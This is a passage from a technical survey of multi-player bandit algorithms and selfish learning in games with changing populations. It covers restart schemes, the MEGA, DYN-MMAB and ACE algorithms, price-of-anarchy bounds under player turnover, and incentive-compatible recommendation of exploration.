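Regret stops growing once all players have settled on the right arms. With high probability, the total regret of n players is at most nT_0 + 2e²n², where T_0 is the number of rounds in the learning period. This bound does not depend on the horizon. Most of it comes from the learning period, since the second term is only about 370 for five players. With ten arms, a gap of 0.1 and a 1% chance of error, the formula for T_0 gives about 170,000 rounds, although Rosenski and colleagues used only 3,000 in their simulations.

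Players who never move again cannot respond to a departure, so Dynamic Musical Chairs restarts the whole procedure every T_1 rounds. This requires several further assumptions:

- The players share a clock, so that they all restart together.
- Nobody enters or leaves during a learning period, which would spoil the count. Newcomers can satisfy this condition by waiting until the period ends.
- The players know a lower bound on the gaps between the best arms.

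Let x be the total number of entries and exits. A short epoch wastes many rounds on learning, while a long one prolongs the harm from each entry or exit, since nobody corrects it before the next restart. If each restart costs C, the total regret is roughly

CT/T_1 + xT_1.

Setting T_1 = √(CT/x) minimizes the total, at 2√(CxT). This matches the bound that Rosenski and colleagues prove, which is of order √(xT), up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the arms and the number of players. Suppose each restart adds C = 10,000 to regret and the horizon is 100 million rounds. With 100 entries and exits, the players should restart every 100,000 rounds, and regret is about 0.2 per round. With 10,000 entries and exits, they should restart every 10,000 rounds, and regret rises to about 2 per round.

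*A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) notes that the same technique can adapt any method designed for a fixed group, but the players must know x in advance to choose the epoch length. Restarts are also wasteful over short horizons. Rosenski and colleagues simulated ten arms and five initial players, with a player leaving or entering at regular intervals. Their method had lower regret than its main competitor, MEGA, over six million rounds, but not over 500,000.

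### Why MEGA can get stuck

Avner and Mannor's MEGA algorithm lets players enter and leave at any time and needs no shared clock. A player explores with probability proportional to 1/t and otherwise picks the arm with the best average reward among those it considers available. After a collision, each player involved keeps trying the arm with a probability that is higher the longer the player has been using it. A player that gives up avoids the arm for a random time of up to t^β rounds.

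For a fixed group, the best choice of β is 2/3, which limits regret to at most order T^(2/3). Avner and Mannor also bound the regret that follows a single departure. An arm that becomes free is normally back in use within t^β rounds, or 10,000 rounds if t is a million. But the player who takes it may leave another good arm empty, which a third player has to find, and so on. In the worst case, this chain makes the bound grow more than threefold with each additional player.

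This guarantee assumes that the players had already settled on the right arms. Rosenski and colleagues give an example in which a newcomer never gets the chance to learn. Suppose one player holds an arm with a mean of 0.9 when a second player enters. Whenever the newcomer tries that arm, the two collide, and the newcomer gives up while the first player persists. The newcomer never sees a reward from the arm, so it settles on another with a mean of 0.5 before the first player leaves.

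By then the newcomer rarely explores. Suppose it explores with probability 1/t in its t-th round, choosing either arm with equal probability, and that it has been present for 100,000 rounds. It has about a 71% chance of not trying the better arm in the next 100,000 rounds, in which case it loses 40,000 in reward. If both periods were ten times as long, the chance would be the same and the loss ten times as large. Expected regret therefore grows in proportion to T. Rosenski and colleagues prove this for a wide range of MEGA's settings, and show that Dynamic Musical Chairs has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, in the same situation.

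### Players who join but never leave

Boursier and Perchet obtain a much smaller regret bound with their second method, DYN-MMAB, by assuming that players stay until the end once they enter. Players may enter at any time, need no shared clock, and cannot distinguish a collision from an ordinary zero reward.

A player picks arms uniformly at random until it settles on one. Collisions with other exploring players lower the average reward of every free arm by the same factor, so they don't affect the ranking of those arms. With ten arms and three other explorers, for example, none of the others picks a given free arm 73% of the time, so arms with means of 0.8 and 0.6 appear to have means of 0.58 and 0.44.

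A player who pulls an arm that another player has settled on receives only zeros, and after a long enough run of them marks the arm as occupied. For an arm with a mean of 0.5 and a horizon of a million rounds, the run must be about 150 rounds long. Once the player has identified the best of the remaining arms, it tries to claim that arm and settles as soon as it receives a positive reward, which proves that nobody else pulled the arm in that round.

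With M players in total by the end, regret is at most of order

M²K log T / μ + MK log T / Δ²,

where μ is the mean of the M-th best arm and Δ is the smallest gap between neighbours among the best M + 1 arms. This grows only logarithmically with the horizon, but it depends on 1/Δ² instead of the usual 1/Δ. For a gap of 0.05, that makes the second term 20 times as large.

Under DYN-MMAB, a player never removes an arm from its list of occupied arms, and a settled player never tries another arm, so a good arm can stay empty indefinitely after someone leaves. Boursier and Perchet suggest restarting the method at intervals, as in Dynamic Musical Chairs, and accept that regret may be large in any interval when a player leaves. *A survey on multi-player bandits* describes a 2019 algorithm by Darak and Hanawal that recovers from entries and exits, but only if enough time passes between them.

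### Players who ignore each other

In Trinh and Combes's simpler approach, each player runs KL-UCB, a refinement of UCB with tighter confidence bounds, as if it were alone, and treats collisions as ordinary zero rewards. An arm that another player is using looks worthless, so players tend to spread out without explicit coordination.

This can fail when two players have identical histories, because they then make identical choices and may collide forever. In simulations with two players and two arms, this happened in almost 200 of 500 runs. Trinh and Combes fix the problem by adding a small random number, of typical size 1/t in round t, to each arm's score. With this change, regret stayed below 1,000 in every run of 10,000 rounds. They prove that the randomized rule is asymptotically optimal for a single player but have no regret bound for several players.

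Trinh and Combes then simulated turnover as a queue with ten arms and a million rounds. Players arrived at random times, stayed for random periods and could not enter when ten were already present. In the busiest case, one player arrived every 1,000 rounds on average and stayed for 10,000, so about eight were present at a time. They write that the players earned 95% of what an all-knowing planner would have earned, though their results table gives 93%. Either way, the loss per round is constant, so regret grows linearly, as expected when players who share no information keep replacing each other.

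Across the six combinations of arrival rate and length of stay, the randomized rule earned 91% to 97% of the planner's reward, while Musical Chairs without restarts earned 69% to 90%. But five of the six cases averaged at most one player present, so they mostly test how quickly a lone player learns. In the busiest case, the only one with frequent competition, Musical Chairs earned 90%, three points less than the randomized rule.

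### How ACE tracks occupied arms

In *Decentralized Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) prove a regret bound for ACE (Adaptive Change between Exploration and Exploitation), an algorithm for players who enter and leave at any time without a shared clock. Players can see collisions and know the horizon T, but don't know the current round or how long they will stay. At most m players are present at once, and m is at most K/2.

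Each player keeps an "occupied list" of arms that it believes others are using, and acts in pairs of rounds. While exploring, it picks a random arm that is not on the list and plays it in both rounds. Once it has settled on an arm, it plays that arm in both rounds of each pair. In either case, with a small probability ε, it uses the second round to check a random arm on the list instead.

Two queues for each arm, which store recent observations, determine when the list changes. The first queue has room for 866 log T entries and records whether both rounds of a pair ended in a collision. The second has room for 570 log T entries and records whether a check found the arm free. Both rules work because occupied and free arms produce different collision rates:

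| Observation | If the arm is occupied | If the arm is free | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rounds of a pair collide | At least 90% | At most 82% | Add to list at 85% |
| A check finds no collision | At most 10% | At least 18% | Remove from list at 14.2% |

The figures for a free arm allow for collisions with other explorers. An explorer picks any particular arm with probability at most 1/m, so even with m players present, a free arm is clear of other explorers at least 1/(2e), or about 18%, of the time. This is why the number of players must not exceed half the number of arms.

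The player changes its behaviour in three situations:

- **Settling.** An exploring player settles on an arm if it has just played the arm twice without a collision and the arm's lower confidence bound is at least as high as the upper confidence bound of every other arm not on the list. One clear round would not be enough, because the arm's user might be away checking another arm. Since a settled player never spends two rounds in a row away from its arm, two players can never settle on the same one.
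- **Moving.** A settled player that removes an arm from its list starts exploring again if that arm might be better than its own.
- **Correcting.** If an exploring player's list contains m or more arms, at least one entry must be wrong, because there are at most m − 1 other players. The player then plays only arms on the list until it has removed enough of them.

The checks are what DYN-MMAB lacks. If the player on the best channel leaves, the others eventually find that channel free and move up.

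### The regret bound and the source of each term

Let N be the number of players who ever take part, and Δ the smallest gap between neighbours among the best m + 1 arms. Fan and colleagues prove that regret is at most

576e·mKN log T / Δ² + 96m^(3/2) N√(T log T) + 7,704m²KN log T + (4e·mKN)².

The first term is the regret from exploring. A player needs on the order of log T / Δ² collision-free pulls to distinguish two arms, and each of the N players has to explore all K arms without help from the others. The factor m appears because a player may have to explore again each time a better arm becomes free.

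The second term comes from the checks. A check wastes one player's round and usually spoils another's, so the proof allows 2εNT for all checks together. But rare checks leave good arms empty for longer. A player may need about 1,141m log T / ε rounds to notice that an arm is free. One departure can also cause up to m players to move, each of whom may remove up to m arms from its list, so there are up to m²N removals in total. Late detection therefore contributes about 1,141m³N log T / ε. The two costs are equal when

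ε = √(1,141m³ log T / (2T)),

and their sum is then the second term. ACE uses this value unless it exceeds 1/K or 1/10, in which case it uses the smaller of those two caps.

The third term covers collisions with settled players whose arms the others have not yet put on the list. The last term, which does not depend on T, covers the wait for two clear rounds and the rare cases in which estimates fail.

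The abstract gives the bound as √(T log T) + log T / Δ², which leaves out m, K and N. If both m and N double, the √T term becomes 5.7 times as large. Players who do not know m can use K/2 instead, but this weakens the guarantee. With 100 arms (K = 100) and at most ten players present (m = 10), the substitution makes the √T term about 11 times as large.

### ACE and UCB in simulation

Fan and colleagues simulated ten players over two million rounds, with 20, 50 or 100 arms. Neighbouring arms differed by 0.05 in mean reward. In one setting, players entered at random times in the first half and left at random times in the second. In the other, players who held the best arms left partway through while others remained.

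In the second setting, the regret of DYN-MMAB and of three other methods grew linearly, while ACE's levelled off. Dynamic Musical Chairs did much worse than ACE, but Fan and colleagues ran it without the shared clock it needs, so this result is weak evidence of how it performs under its own assumptions.

The conference version of *Decentralized Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares UCB with ACE using 20 arms and random entry times. UCB, with each player again acting as if alone, did about as well as ACE at first, but its regret later began to rise rapidly at all four confidence widths tested.

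UCB fails for much the same reason as MEGA. Suppose a newcomer gets only zeros from the best arm, because another player holds it, and settles on an arm with a mean of 0.5. If UCB uses log t in place of log T, the newcomer tries the best arm again only when √(2 log t / n) exceeds about 0.5, where n is the number of earlier tries. That allows about 8 log t tries by round t, so the round number of each try is about 13% higher than that of the one before. If the other player leaves around round one million, the newcomer may not notice for up to 133,000 rounds. With the fixed log T in the earlier formula, the newcomer would stop trying the best arm.

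The length of stay probably explains why a similar rule did so well in Trinh and Combes's queue. Players there stayed 10,000 rounds or fewer on average, and the wait at round 10,000 would be at most about 1,300 rounds. Fan and colleagues' players stayed an average of 1.2 million rounds in the case with ten players and random entry times.

That setting also has little turnover. All ten players enter before anyone leaves, so no newcomer replaces a departed player.

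### How long a horizon the guarantee needs

The simulations cannot have used all the constants from the theorem. Under Fan and colleagues' confidence bounds, a player needs about 24 log T / Δ², or 139,000, collision-free pulls to separate two arms that differ by 0.05. A player that explores 20 arms for two million rounds plays each only about 100,000 times, so it would never settle. The paper does not state the simulations' checking rate or queue lengths. Its results therefore support the design of ACE more than the settings in the theorem.

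The prescribed checking rate has a similar problem. For m = 10 and T = 2,000,000, the formula gives ε = 2.03, which is impossible for a probability. With 20 arms, the cap of 1/K = 0.05 applies until T reaches about 5.1 billion rounds, or 59 days at Trinh and Combes's scale of 1,000 rounds per second. For shorter horizons, increasing T does not reduce the checking rate, and each settled player uses one round in 40 for checks. The proof of the √T term uses the uncapped rate, so it does not establish that term for these horizons.

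Even at this rate, players would detect departures slowly. In a run of two million rounds, a player has to find an arm free 1,175 times before removing it from the list. With nine arms on the list, this takes about 423,000 rounds on average, even if every check of the free arm succeeds.

For the same ten players and 20 arms, the first term of the bound alone is about 18 billion at T = 2,000,000. Ten players with rewards of at most 1 cannot lose more than 20 million over those rounds. The full bound falls below the trivial limit of 10T only after about four billion rounds.

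Steady turnover weakens ACE's guarantee further, because the √T term in its bound is proportional to N. The bound is sublinear only if N grows more slowly than √(T / log T), whereas Dynamic Musical Chairs only needs x, the total number of entries and exits, to grow more slowly than T. Each player enters once and leaves at most once, so x is at most 2N. For 10,000 players, replacing √N with N makes the bound 100 times as large, leaving aside the other factors. But ACE does not need the shared clock, the known gap or the restrictions on when players may move.

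Part of this dependence on N seems avoidable. The proof counts the checks as if all N players were present for the whole horizon, although at most m are present at once. Replacing N with m in that step limits the regret from checks to at most about 2εmT. Players who knew N in advance could then set ε to balance this against the regret from late detection, which would give a term of order m²√(NT log T). This term would grow with the square root of turnover, as the bound for Dynamic Musical Chairs does.

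## Does selfish learning stay efficient when players keep being replaced?

The radio players in the previous section followed a common rule even when it left them with a worse channel. Drivers choosing a route and advertisers bidding for space care only about their own results. Selfish choices can waste reward even in a fixed group, but game theorists have good bounds on the loss. The usual proof of these bounds assumes that each player has time to learn one good action, which turnover can prevent.

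### The price of anarchy

Suppose two drivers travel to the same town every day. The short road takes one hour if one driver uses it and two hours if both do. The long road always takes two hours. If both take the short road, they spend four hours in total, and neither can save time by switching. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own action. But if one of them took the long road, the total would be only three hours.

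The price of anarchy is the worst-case ratio between the total cost of selfish play and the lowest possible total cost. Here it is 4/3. In games where players seek rewards, it is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare that selfish play produces. In routing games where the delay on each road rises linearly with the number of drivers, the price of anarchy is at most 5/2.

The proof uses a property called smoothness, which Tim Roughgarden introduced. Let C(s) be the total cost when the players choose actions s, and let s* be another set of actions. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if

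Σ cost of player i after switching alone to its action in s* ≤ λ C(s*) + μ C(s).

Routing games with linear delays are (5/3, 1/3)-smooth. In the example, let s put both drivers on the short road, and let s* move the second driver to the long one. Each driver would still spend two hours if they alone followed s*, so the left side is 4. The right side is 5/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 4, or about 6.3.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by switching, so C(s) is at most the left side. Rearranging gives C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s*), so C(s) is at most 5/2 times the optimum in these routing games.

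Players don't have to reach an equilibrium for this argument to work. Suppose they repeat the game for many rounds, and each uses a no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Each player's average cost is then at most the cost of always playing its part in the optimum, plus its average regret r. Adding up the n players and applying smoothness in every round limits the average total cost to

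λ/(1 − μ) × OPT + n r/(1 − μ),

where OPT is the lowest possible total cost. In a fixed group, r shrinks towards zero, so the guarantee approaches the one for equilibria.

### Where the proof needs a fixed population

This argument compares each player with one fixed action, but turnover can change which action that should be, even for players who stay. Suppose the best plan puts driver 1 on the short road and driver 2 on the long one. If a newcomer who can use only the short road replaces driver 2, the best plan moves driver 1 to the long road. Driver 1 may have no regret relative to always taking the short road, but this no longer helps to bound the group's cost.

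Replacing a single player can change the efficient assignment for everyone. Suppose 101 advertisers each want one of 101 slots. Advertisers 1 to 100 can each use the slot with their own number or the next one, and advertiser 101 can use only slot 101. Everyone gets a slot if each advertiser takes the one with its own number. If a newcomer who can use only slot 1 replaces advertiser 101, the other 100 must all move up by one slot to give everyone a slot.

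However, leaving those 100 in place still serves 100 of the 101 advertisers. A slightly worse solution can therefore be much more stable than the optimum, and Lykouris and colleagues use such solutions to extend the proof to changing populations.

### Three conditions for efficient play

In their model, described earlier, each player leaves with probability p after every round, and an adversary chooses the newcomers. Most of their results also hold when the adversary chooses who leaves, as long as the number of replacements per round is limited. They prove that selfish play stays efficient if three conditions hold:

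1. Every player has low adaptive regret. On every interval of rounds, it does nearly as well as the best fixed action for that interval.
2. The game is smooth with respect to any feasible solution, not just the optimum.
3. There is a sequence of solutions, each within a factor α of the optimum, in which any one player's part rarely changes.

Nobody has to calculate the stable solutions or tell the players about them. They serve only as a benchmark in the proof.

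An algorithm called AdaNormalHedge, by Luo and Schapire, meets the first condition. On an interval of ℓ rounds ending by round τ, its expected regret is at most

C_R √(ℓ ln(Nτ)),

where N is the number of actions and C_R is a constant below 2. Like most such algorithms, it gives less weight to the distant past. It also needs full information, so a driver must find out after each trip how long every other route would have taken.

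The proof treats a newcomer as taking over the place of the player it replaces. Suppose the part assigned to a place changes K times in T rounds, counting each replacement as a change. This divides the horizon into K + 1 periods, each with a fixed part. Regret in a period is proportional to the square root of its length, so the total is largest when all periods are equally long. It is then C_R √((K + 1) T ln(NT)). Smoothness again turns the players' regrets into a bound on the average total cost:

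λα/(1 − μ) × average OPT + n/(1 − μ) × C_R √((k + 1) ln(NT)/T),

where k is the expected number of changes, averaged over the n places. The second term depends on how long a player's own part lasts. Many players can change in every round without raising it, provided that each replacement affects few of the others. The T inside the logarithm can also be replaced with roughly 1/p, the average length of a stay, so the bound does not weaken as the horizon grows.

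### Stable solutions from greedy algorithms

The first application is a set of simultaneous first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder for each item wins it and pays its own bid. Each bidder wants at most one item per round. A greedy algorithm goes through all bidder-item pairs from highest value to lowest and matches each pair if both are still unmatched. The resulting matching has at least half the best possible welfare.

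To make this solution stable, Lykouris and colleagues round each value down to one of a series of layers, each a factor 1 + ε above the last. A bidder can take over an item, or move to a different one, only if this raises the layer of the match. If values range from 0.1 to 1 and ε is 0.1, there are about 25 layers. Every reassignment raises the sum of the layers of all current matches by at least one. The sum falls only when a bidder who holds an item leaves, and then by at most 25. In the long run, there are therefore at most about 25 reassignments per departure, however many bidders there are.

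Selfish bidding can lose up to half the welfare of the greedy solution, which may itself achieve only half the optimal welfare. The players' total welfare is therefore guaranteed to be at least close to a quarter of the optimum.

The same method works for sharing bandwidth, where each player pays its bid and receives a proportional share of the link. The link can be divided into small segments, each treated as an item. A greedy algorithm can assign these items almost optimally if each player values extra bandwidth less as its share grows.

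### Stable solutions from differential privacy

In a routing game, a newcomer can slightly affect every other driver, so greedy methods are less suitable. Lykouris and colleagues instead use differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing any individual's data. A differentially private algorithm randomizes its output so that changing one person's data barely changes the probability of any result. In the game, this means that replacing one player must barely change the probabilities of the solutions assigned to the others.

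The proof coordinates the random draws across rounds so that the solution stays the same from one round to the next as often as the probabilities allow. If the draws were independent, the solutions could differ completely between rounds even when the probabilities changed only slightly.

Suppose each replacement changes any other given player's part with probability q. An average of np players are replaced per round, so a player's part changes at a rate of about p + npq per round. If q is 5/n, this rate is about 6p, regardless of the number of players. For known private algorithms, nq grows with n, but no faster than a power of log n.

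| Game | Method | Guarantee, for small error | Effect of n on the permitted turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auctions, one item per bidder | Greedy | About 1/4 of the best welfare | None |
| Sharing bandwidth | Greedy | About 27% of the best welfare | None |
| Routing with linear delays | Privacy | Cost at most about 2.5 times the lowest | Polylogarithmic |
| Markets with many copies of each item | Privacy | About 1/2 of the best welfare | Polylogarithmic |

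The last result covers bidders who want several items, provided that raising the price of some items never reduces their demand for the others.

### Comparison with restarting after every change

A simpler approach would be to announce every replacement and have all the players restart their learning algorithms. On average, 1/(np) rounds pass between replacements, so average regret is of order √(np). Keeping it below ε requires p to be at most about ε²/n. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that limit is one in a million. Players would stay for a million rounds on average, and there would be one replacement across the whole group every 100 rounds.

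The results for adaptive learners do not require announcements, and the turnover they permit depends much less on the number of players, n. If the group grew from 10,000 to 100 million players, the turnover limit for restarting would fall by a factor of 10,000, to one in ten billion. In the routing theorem for a network with two roads, the dependence on n would lower the limit only by a factor of about seven.

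But the constants in that theorem are very small. The permitted p is proportional to η⁴/m¹⁰, where m is the number of roads and η is the permitted relative error. For two roads, 10,000 drivers and η = 0.1, the formula gives a value below 10⁻¹⁵, even with C_R = 1. This is far below the one-in-a-million figure for restarting, although that figure leaves out constants. The theorem shows that large groups can tolerate nearly the same replacement probability as small ones, but it does not give a realistic value for it.

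The auction theorem is less extreme, but with values between 0.1 and 1, ε = 0.1, C_R = 1 and a logarithmic factor of 30, it still requires players to stay for about 800 million rounds on average. An advertiser who took part in 1,000 auctions a second would reach this in just over nine days.

### How much players lose during short stays

Consider a player with ten actions who stays for 100 rounds. Setting C_R = 1, the AdaNormalHedge bound on its average regret is

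√(ln(10 × 100)/100) ≈ 0.26 per round,

when costs lie between 0 and 1. With C_R = 2, it would be 0.53. If the player's part in the stable solution changed four times during the stay, even the lower figure would rise to about 0.59. Reducing it to 0.1 would take a stay of about 900 rounds with no changes.

This can remove most of the guarantee's value. Suppose the best routing plan has an average cost of 0.2 per driver per round. Long-lived drivers with negligible regret would have an average cost of at most 0.5. If drivers instead stay for exactly 100 rounds and nothing else changes, the bound rises by 0.26/(1 − 1/3) to about 0.89, or 4.5 times the optimum. That rules out little, since no driver's cost per round can exceed 1.

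If players leave at random after an average of 100 rounds, about a quarter leave within 29 rounds. The upper bound on regret for a 29-round stay is 0.44 per round, though actual regret may be smaller. But against an adversary, no algorithm can make regret per round fall faster than one over the square root of the length of stay.

### Faster learning with approximate regret

Foster, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in Games*, avoid this square root by allowing players a small percentage of extra cost. An algorithm has low approximate regret if

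(1 − ε) × player's total cost ≤ total cost of any fixed action + A/ε,

where A depends on the algorithm. For Hedge, a standard algorithm that lowers an action's probability exponentially as its costs add up, A is the logarithm of the number of actions, d. With ten actions and ε = 0.1, the last term is 23, however long the player stays. Over 10,000 rounds, this is 0.0023 per round, compared with 0.034 under the AdaNormalHedge bound. In return, the player may pay about 11% more than the best action costs. For a stay of 100 rounds, however, the term is 0.23 per round, hardly better than before.

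In a fixed group, these players' average total cost is at most λ/(1 − μ − ε) times the optimum, plus a term that shrinks as 1/T. For routing with linear delays, the factor is 2.94 with ε = 0.1 and 2.54 with ε = 0.01, compared with 2.5 for exact equilibria.

Hedge adapts too slowly to turnover. Suppose one road's loss is 1 higher than another's for 1,000 rounds, and then the difference reverses. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first road's probability falls to about e⁻¹⁰⁰ and takes another 1,000 rounds to catch up. Noisy Hedge adds a small amount of random choice in every round, so no action's probability falls below 1/(dT). With ten roads (d = 10) and a million rounds (T = 10⁶), the first road catches up after about 160 rounds. Noisy Hedge also stores only the d current probabilities, while AdaNormalHedge's memory use grows with the horizon.

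Against a benchmark that changes K times, Noisy Hedge satisfies the same inequality with A/ε multiplied by K + 1 and A equal to 2 log(dT). Foster and colleagues' Proposition 8 combines this with smoothness and a stable solution. It limits the average total cost to

λα/(1 − μ − ε) × average OPT + (n + K_total)/T × A/(ε(1 − μ − ε)),

where K_total is the expected number of changes in all players' parts.

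The second term is now proportional to the rate of change instead of its square root, which permits more turnover. Suppose each replacement changes the parts of κ players on average, and the optimum costs at least γ per player per round. Leaving out constants, the two approaches compare as follows:

- With adaptive regret, the loss per player is √(κp log(dT)). Keeping it below εγ requires p ≤ ε²γ²/(κ log(dT)).
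- With approximate regret, the loss is κp log(dT)/ε. Keeping it below εγ requires only p ≤ ε²γ/(κ log(dT)).

The permitted turnover is therefore higher by a factor of 1/γ. With ε = γ = 0.1, κ = 5 and a logarithmic term equal to 16, the required average stay falls from 800,000 rounds to 80,000.

### Players who return and changes that players can predict

These theorems allow an adversary to choose every newcomer. Turnover is less disruptive when the same players come and go. In *Gradient Dynamics in Linear Quadratic Network Games* (2023), players from a fixed set take part at random, like online sellers who sometimes run out of stock. An absent player keeps its strategy and resumes from it later. The players learn the Nash equilibrium of the average network, which with high probability is close to an equilibrium of each round's game. *Learning in Time-Varying Monotone Network Games with Dynamic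 Populations* (2024) uses a similar model and contrasts it with permanent replacement.

Players may also be able to predict changes, as when a road fills with tourists every weekend. *Prediction-Aware Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lets players forecast their payoffs before they act. It recovers welfare guarantees known for unchanging games, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the number of prediction errors. So frequent turnover does little harm if players can foresee its effects.

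### Combining turnover with bandit feedback

Drivers usually know only how long their own route took. Foster and colleagues prove that players with such bandit feedback can reach efficient outcomes, but their proof covers only a fixed population. Their result on turnover assumes full information. Later work on changing games often makes the same assumption, as *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games* (2023) does.

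Players with only bandit feedback cannot be guaranteed to meet the original condition of low adaptive regret. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) proves that, for any fixed ε > 0, no bandit algorithm can guarantee regret of order |I|^(1−ε), up to logarithmic factors, on every interval I, where |I| is the interval's length.

To see why, suppose arm 1 always pays 0.5 and arm 2 pays nothing. A learner with regret of at most 1,000 over a million rounds can try arm 2 at most 2,000 times on average. If we split those rounds into 10,000 blocks of 100, the learner has at most a 20% chance of trying arm 2 in at least one of the blocks. Suppose arm 2 pays 1 during that block. With at least 80% probability, the learner never notices and loses 50, so its expected regret over those 100 rounds is at least 40. With full information, it would have seen the change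 immediately.

However, the proof of efficiency only requires each player to do well overall against a benchmark that changes a limited number of times, not to have low regret on every interval. *Distributed No-Regret Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a survey, notes that low adaptive regret implies this weaker property, which is achievable with bandit feedback.

*Small-loss bounds for online learning with partial information* (Lykouris, Sridharan and Tardos, 2017) uses this to combine bandit feedback with turnover in games where players minimize costs. The method turns a full-information algorithm into a bandit algorithm by estimating every arm's cost, dividing each observed cost by the probability of choosing that arm. These estimates are correct on average but very large for arms the player rarely picks. To keep them from getting too large, the algorithm temporarily freezes any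 arm whose probability is below about ε/d, neither playing it nor updating its estimate. As costs build up on the arms in use, their probabilities fall and frozen arms return. A driver therefore keeps testing other roads when the current one is slow, but rarely needs to when it has almost no delay.

The resulting bound on approximate regret has the same form as the one for Noisy Hedge, with an extra factor of d. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the bound permits a loss of order d log(dT)/ε for each change in the benchmark. In the two-arm example, with ε = 0.1 and two changes, the allowance is about 580, so a shortfall of 50 in one block is well within it.

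Applying this bound in Proposition 8 reduces the permitted turnover by a factor of about d. With ten roads, the average stay in the earlier example would have to rise from 80,000 rounds to about 800,000. A learner could avoid the impossibility result by making one more observation per round. *Adaptive Regret for Bandits Made Possible* (2024) proves that a learner who can query two losses per round can achieve regret of order √ℓ on every interval of ℓ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. A driver who looked up the travel time on one other road each day could therefore meet Lykouris and colleagues' original condition, up to those factors.

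## Why would an agent who will soon leave explore?

The drivers and bidders in the previous section tried different actions because they expected to stay long enough to use what they learned. An agent who acts only once takes the whole risk of a low reward when trying an uncertain arm, while only later agents can use the information. Most of the regret bounds in earlier sections avoid this conflict by assuming that every agent follows the learning rule.

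### How short-lived agents settle on the worse arm

Suppose a town has two restaurants, Old and New, and each visitor eats at one of them once before leaving. A restaurant gives every visitor the same reward. Old is worth 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, so its expected reward is 0.5. New is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.4. Visitors know these odds, and a review site publishes every result.

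The first visitor chooses Old. If Old turns out to be worth 0.3, the second visitor tries New, and everyone after that knows which restaurant is better. If Old is worth 0.7, nobody ever tries New, because its expected reward is only 0.4. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, Old is worth 0.7 and New is worth 1, so every visitor gets 0.3 less than New would have given them. This case adds 0.06 to each visitor's expected loss, however many visitors arrive.

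*Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) proves a general version of this result for two arms that also covers noisy rewards. If agents see the full history and always choose the arm with the higher expected reward, the probability that they never try the second arm is at least the difference between the arms' initial expected rewards. For the two restaurants, this lower bound is 0.1 and the actual probability is 0.5. Under mild conditions, the agents' regret is linear. Inherited data greatly reduced regret for the successive learners described earlier, but only because each was willing to explore.

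Exploring is more worthwhile for someone who stays longer. If Old is worth 0.7, trying New for one night loses 0.3 on average and gains 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 on each later night, so only someone staying at least four nights would try it. For a town that expects another 1,000 visits, the test is worth about 120.

### Recommending exploration without paying for it

Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, study a planner who sees every result but tells each agent only which arm to choose. The agents know the planner's policy and follow a recommendation only if the recommended arm has the highest expected reward given that recommendation. A policy that always meets this condition is called incentive compatible.

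Suppose the review site stops publishing results and adopts this policy:

1. It recommends Old to the first visitor.
2. If Old is worth 0.3, it recommends New to the second visitor. If Old is worth 0.7, it recommends New with probability 1/3 and Old otherwise.
3. If the second visitor tried New, it recommends the better restaurant to the third visitor. Otherwise it recommends New.
4. It recommends the better restaurant to everyone else.

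Six equally likely cases show why the second visitor accepts. Old is worth 0.3 in three of them and 0.7 in the other three. The site recommends New in all three 0.3 cases and in one of the 0.7 cases. In the four cases where the site recommends New, Old is worth an average of (3 × 0.3 + 0.7)/4 = 0.4. This equals New's expected reward, so the visitor has no reason to refuse. The chance that the second visitor tries New rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Slivkins proves that no messages could raise it above (0.7 − 0.5)/(0.7 − 0.4) = 2/3.

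The third visitor cannot tell whether the site recommends New because the second visitor found it better or because nobody has tried it. Given the recommendation, New has an expected reward of 0.67 and Old only 0.57, so the third visitor accepts too. After that visit, the site has data showing what both restaurants are worth.

| Expected loss | Published reviews | Recommendations only |
|---|---|---|
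| First visitor | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Second visitor | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Third visitor | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Each later visitor | 0.06 | 0 |
| Total for 1,000 visitors | 60 | 0.54 |

The second and third visitors would do better if reviews were published, but neither expects to do worse than they would by going to Old without any information.

For two arms with fixed rewards, Kremer and colleagues show that the best policy uses a rising series of thresholds. The worse the first arm is, the earlier the planner asks an agent to test the second. The number of agents who may have to explore has a limit that does not depend on T, so the average loss per agent shrinks as 1/T. The policy works only if the first arm has some chance of paying less than the second arm's expected reward. If Old could never be worth less than 0.4, no recommendation would persuade anyone to try New.

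Che and Hörner (2015), in *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, find a similar pattern for a new product. The best recommender system over-recommends the product to a fraction of early users. It does this very rarely just after the release, then more often, and stops if the product looks bad enough. Users will follow recommendations only if enough of them are genuine, and a site has few genuine ones at first, so it can hide little exploration among them.

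### What hidden exploration adds to regret

Restaurants have good and bad nights, so one visit does not show how good a restaurant is on average. For noisy rewards, Slivkins describes a method that hides a little exploration among many honest recommendations. With probability ε, the site recommends an arm chosen for exploration. Otherwise, it recommends the arm with the higher expected reward given its data.

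Let G be the second arm's lead in expected reward given those data. Agents accept if ε is less than a third of the average of G, counting negative values as zero. After one visit to Old in the example, G is 0.1 or −0.3 with equal probability, so this average is 0.05 and ε must be below 1/60. At that rate, the site would need about 60,000 visitors to get 1,000 exploratory visits.

Mansour and colleagues prove that incentive-compatible exploration need not change the rate at which regret grows. Their algorithm has regret of at most

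c_P + c_0 × min{K log T / Δ, √(KT log T)},

where c_0 is a fixed constant and c_P depends on the agents' initial beliefs. The second part matches the usual bounds for a learner who can choose every arm directly. They also show how to convert any bandit algorithm into an incentive-compatible one, which multiplies its regret, averaged over the initial beliefs, by at most a constant that depends on those beliefs.

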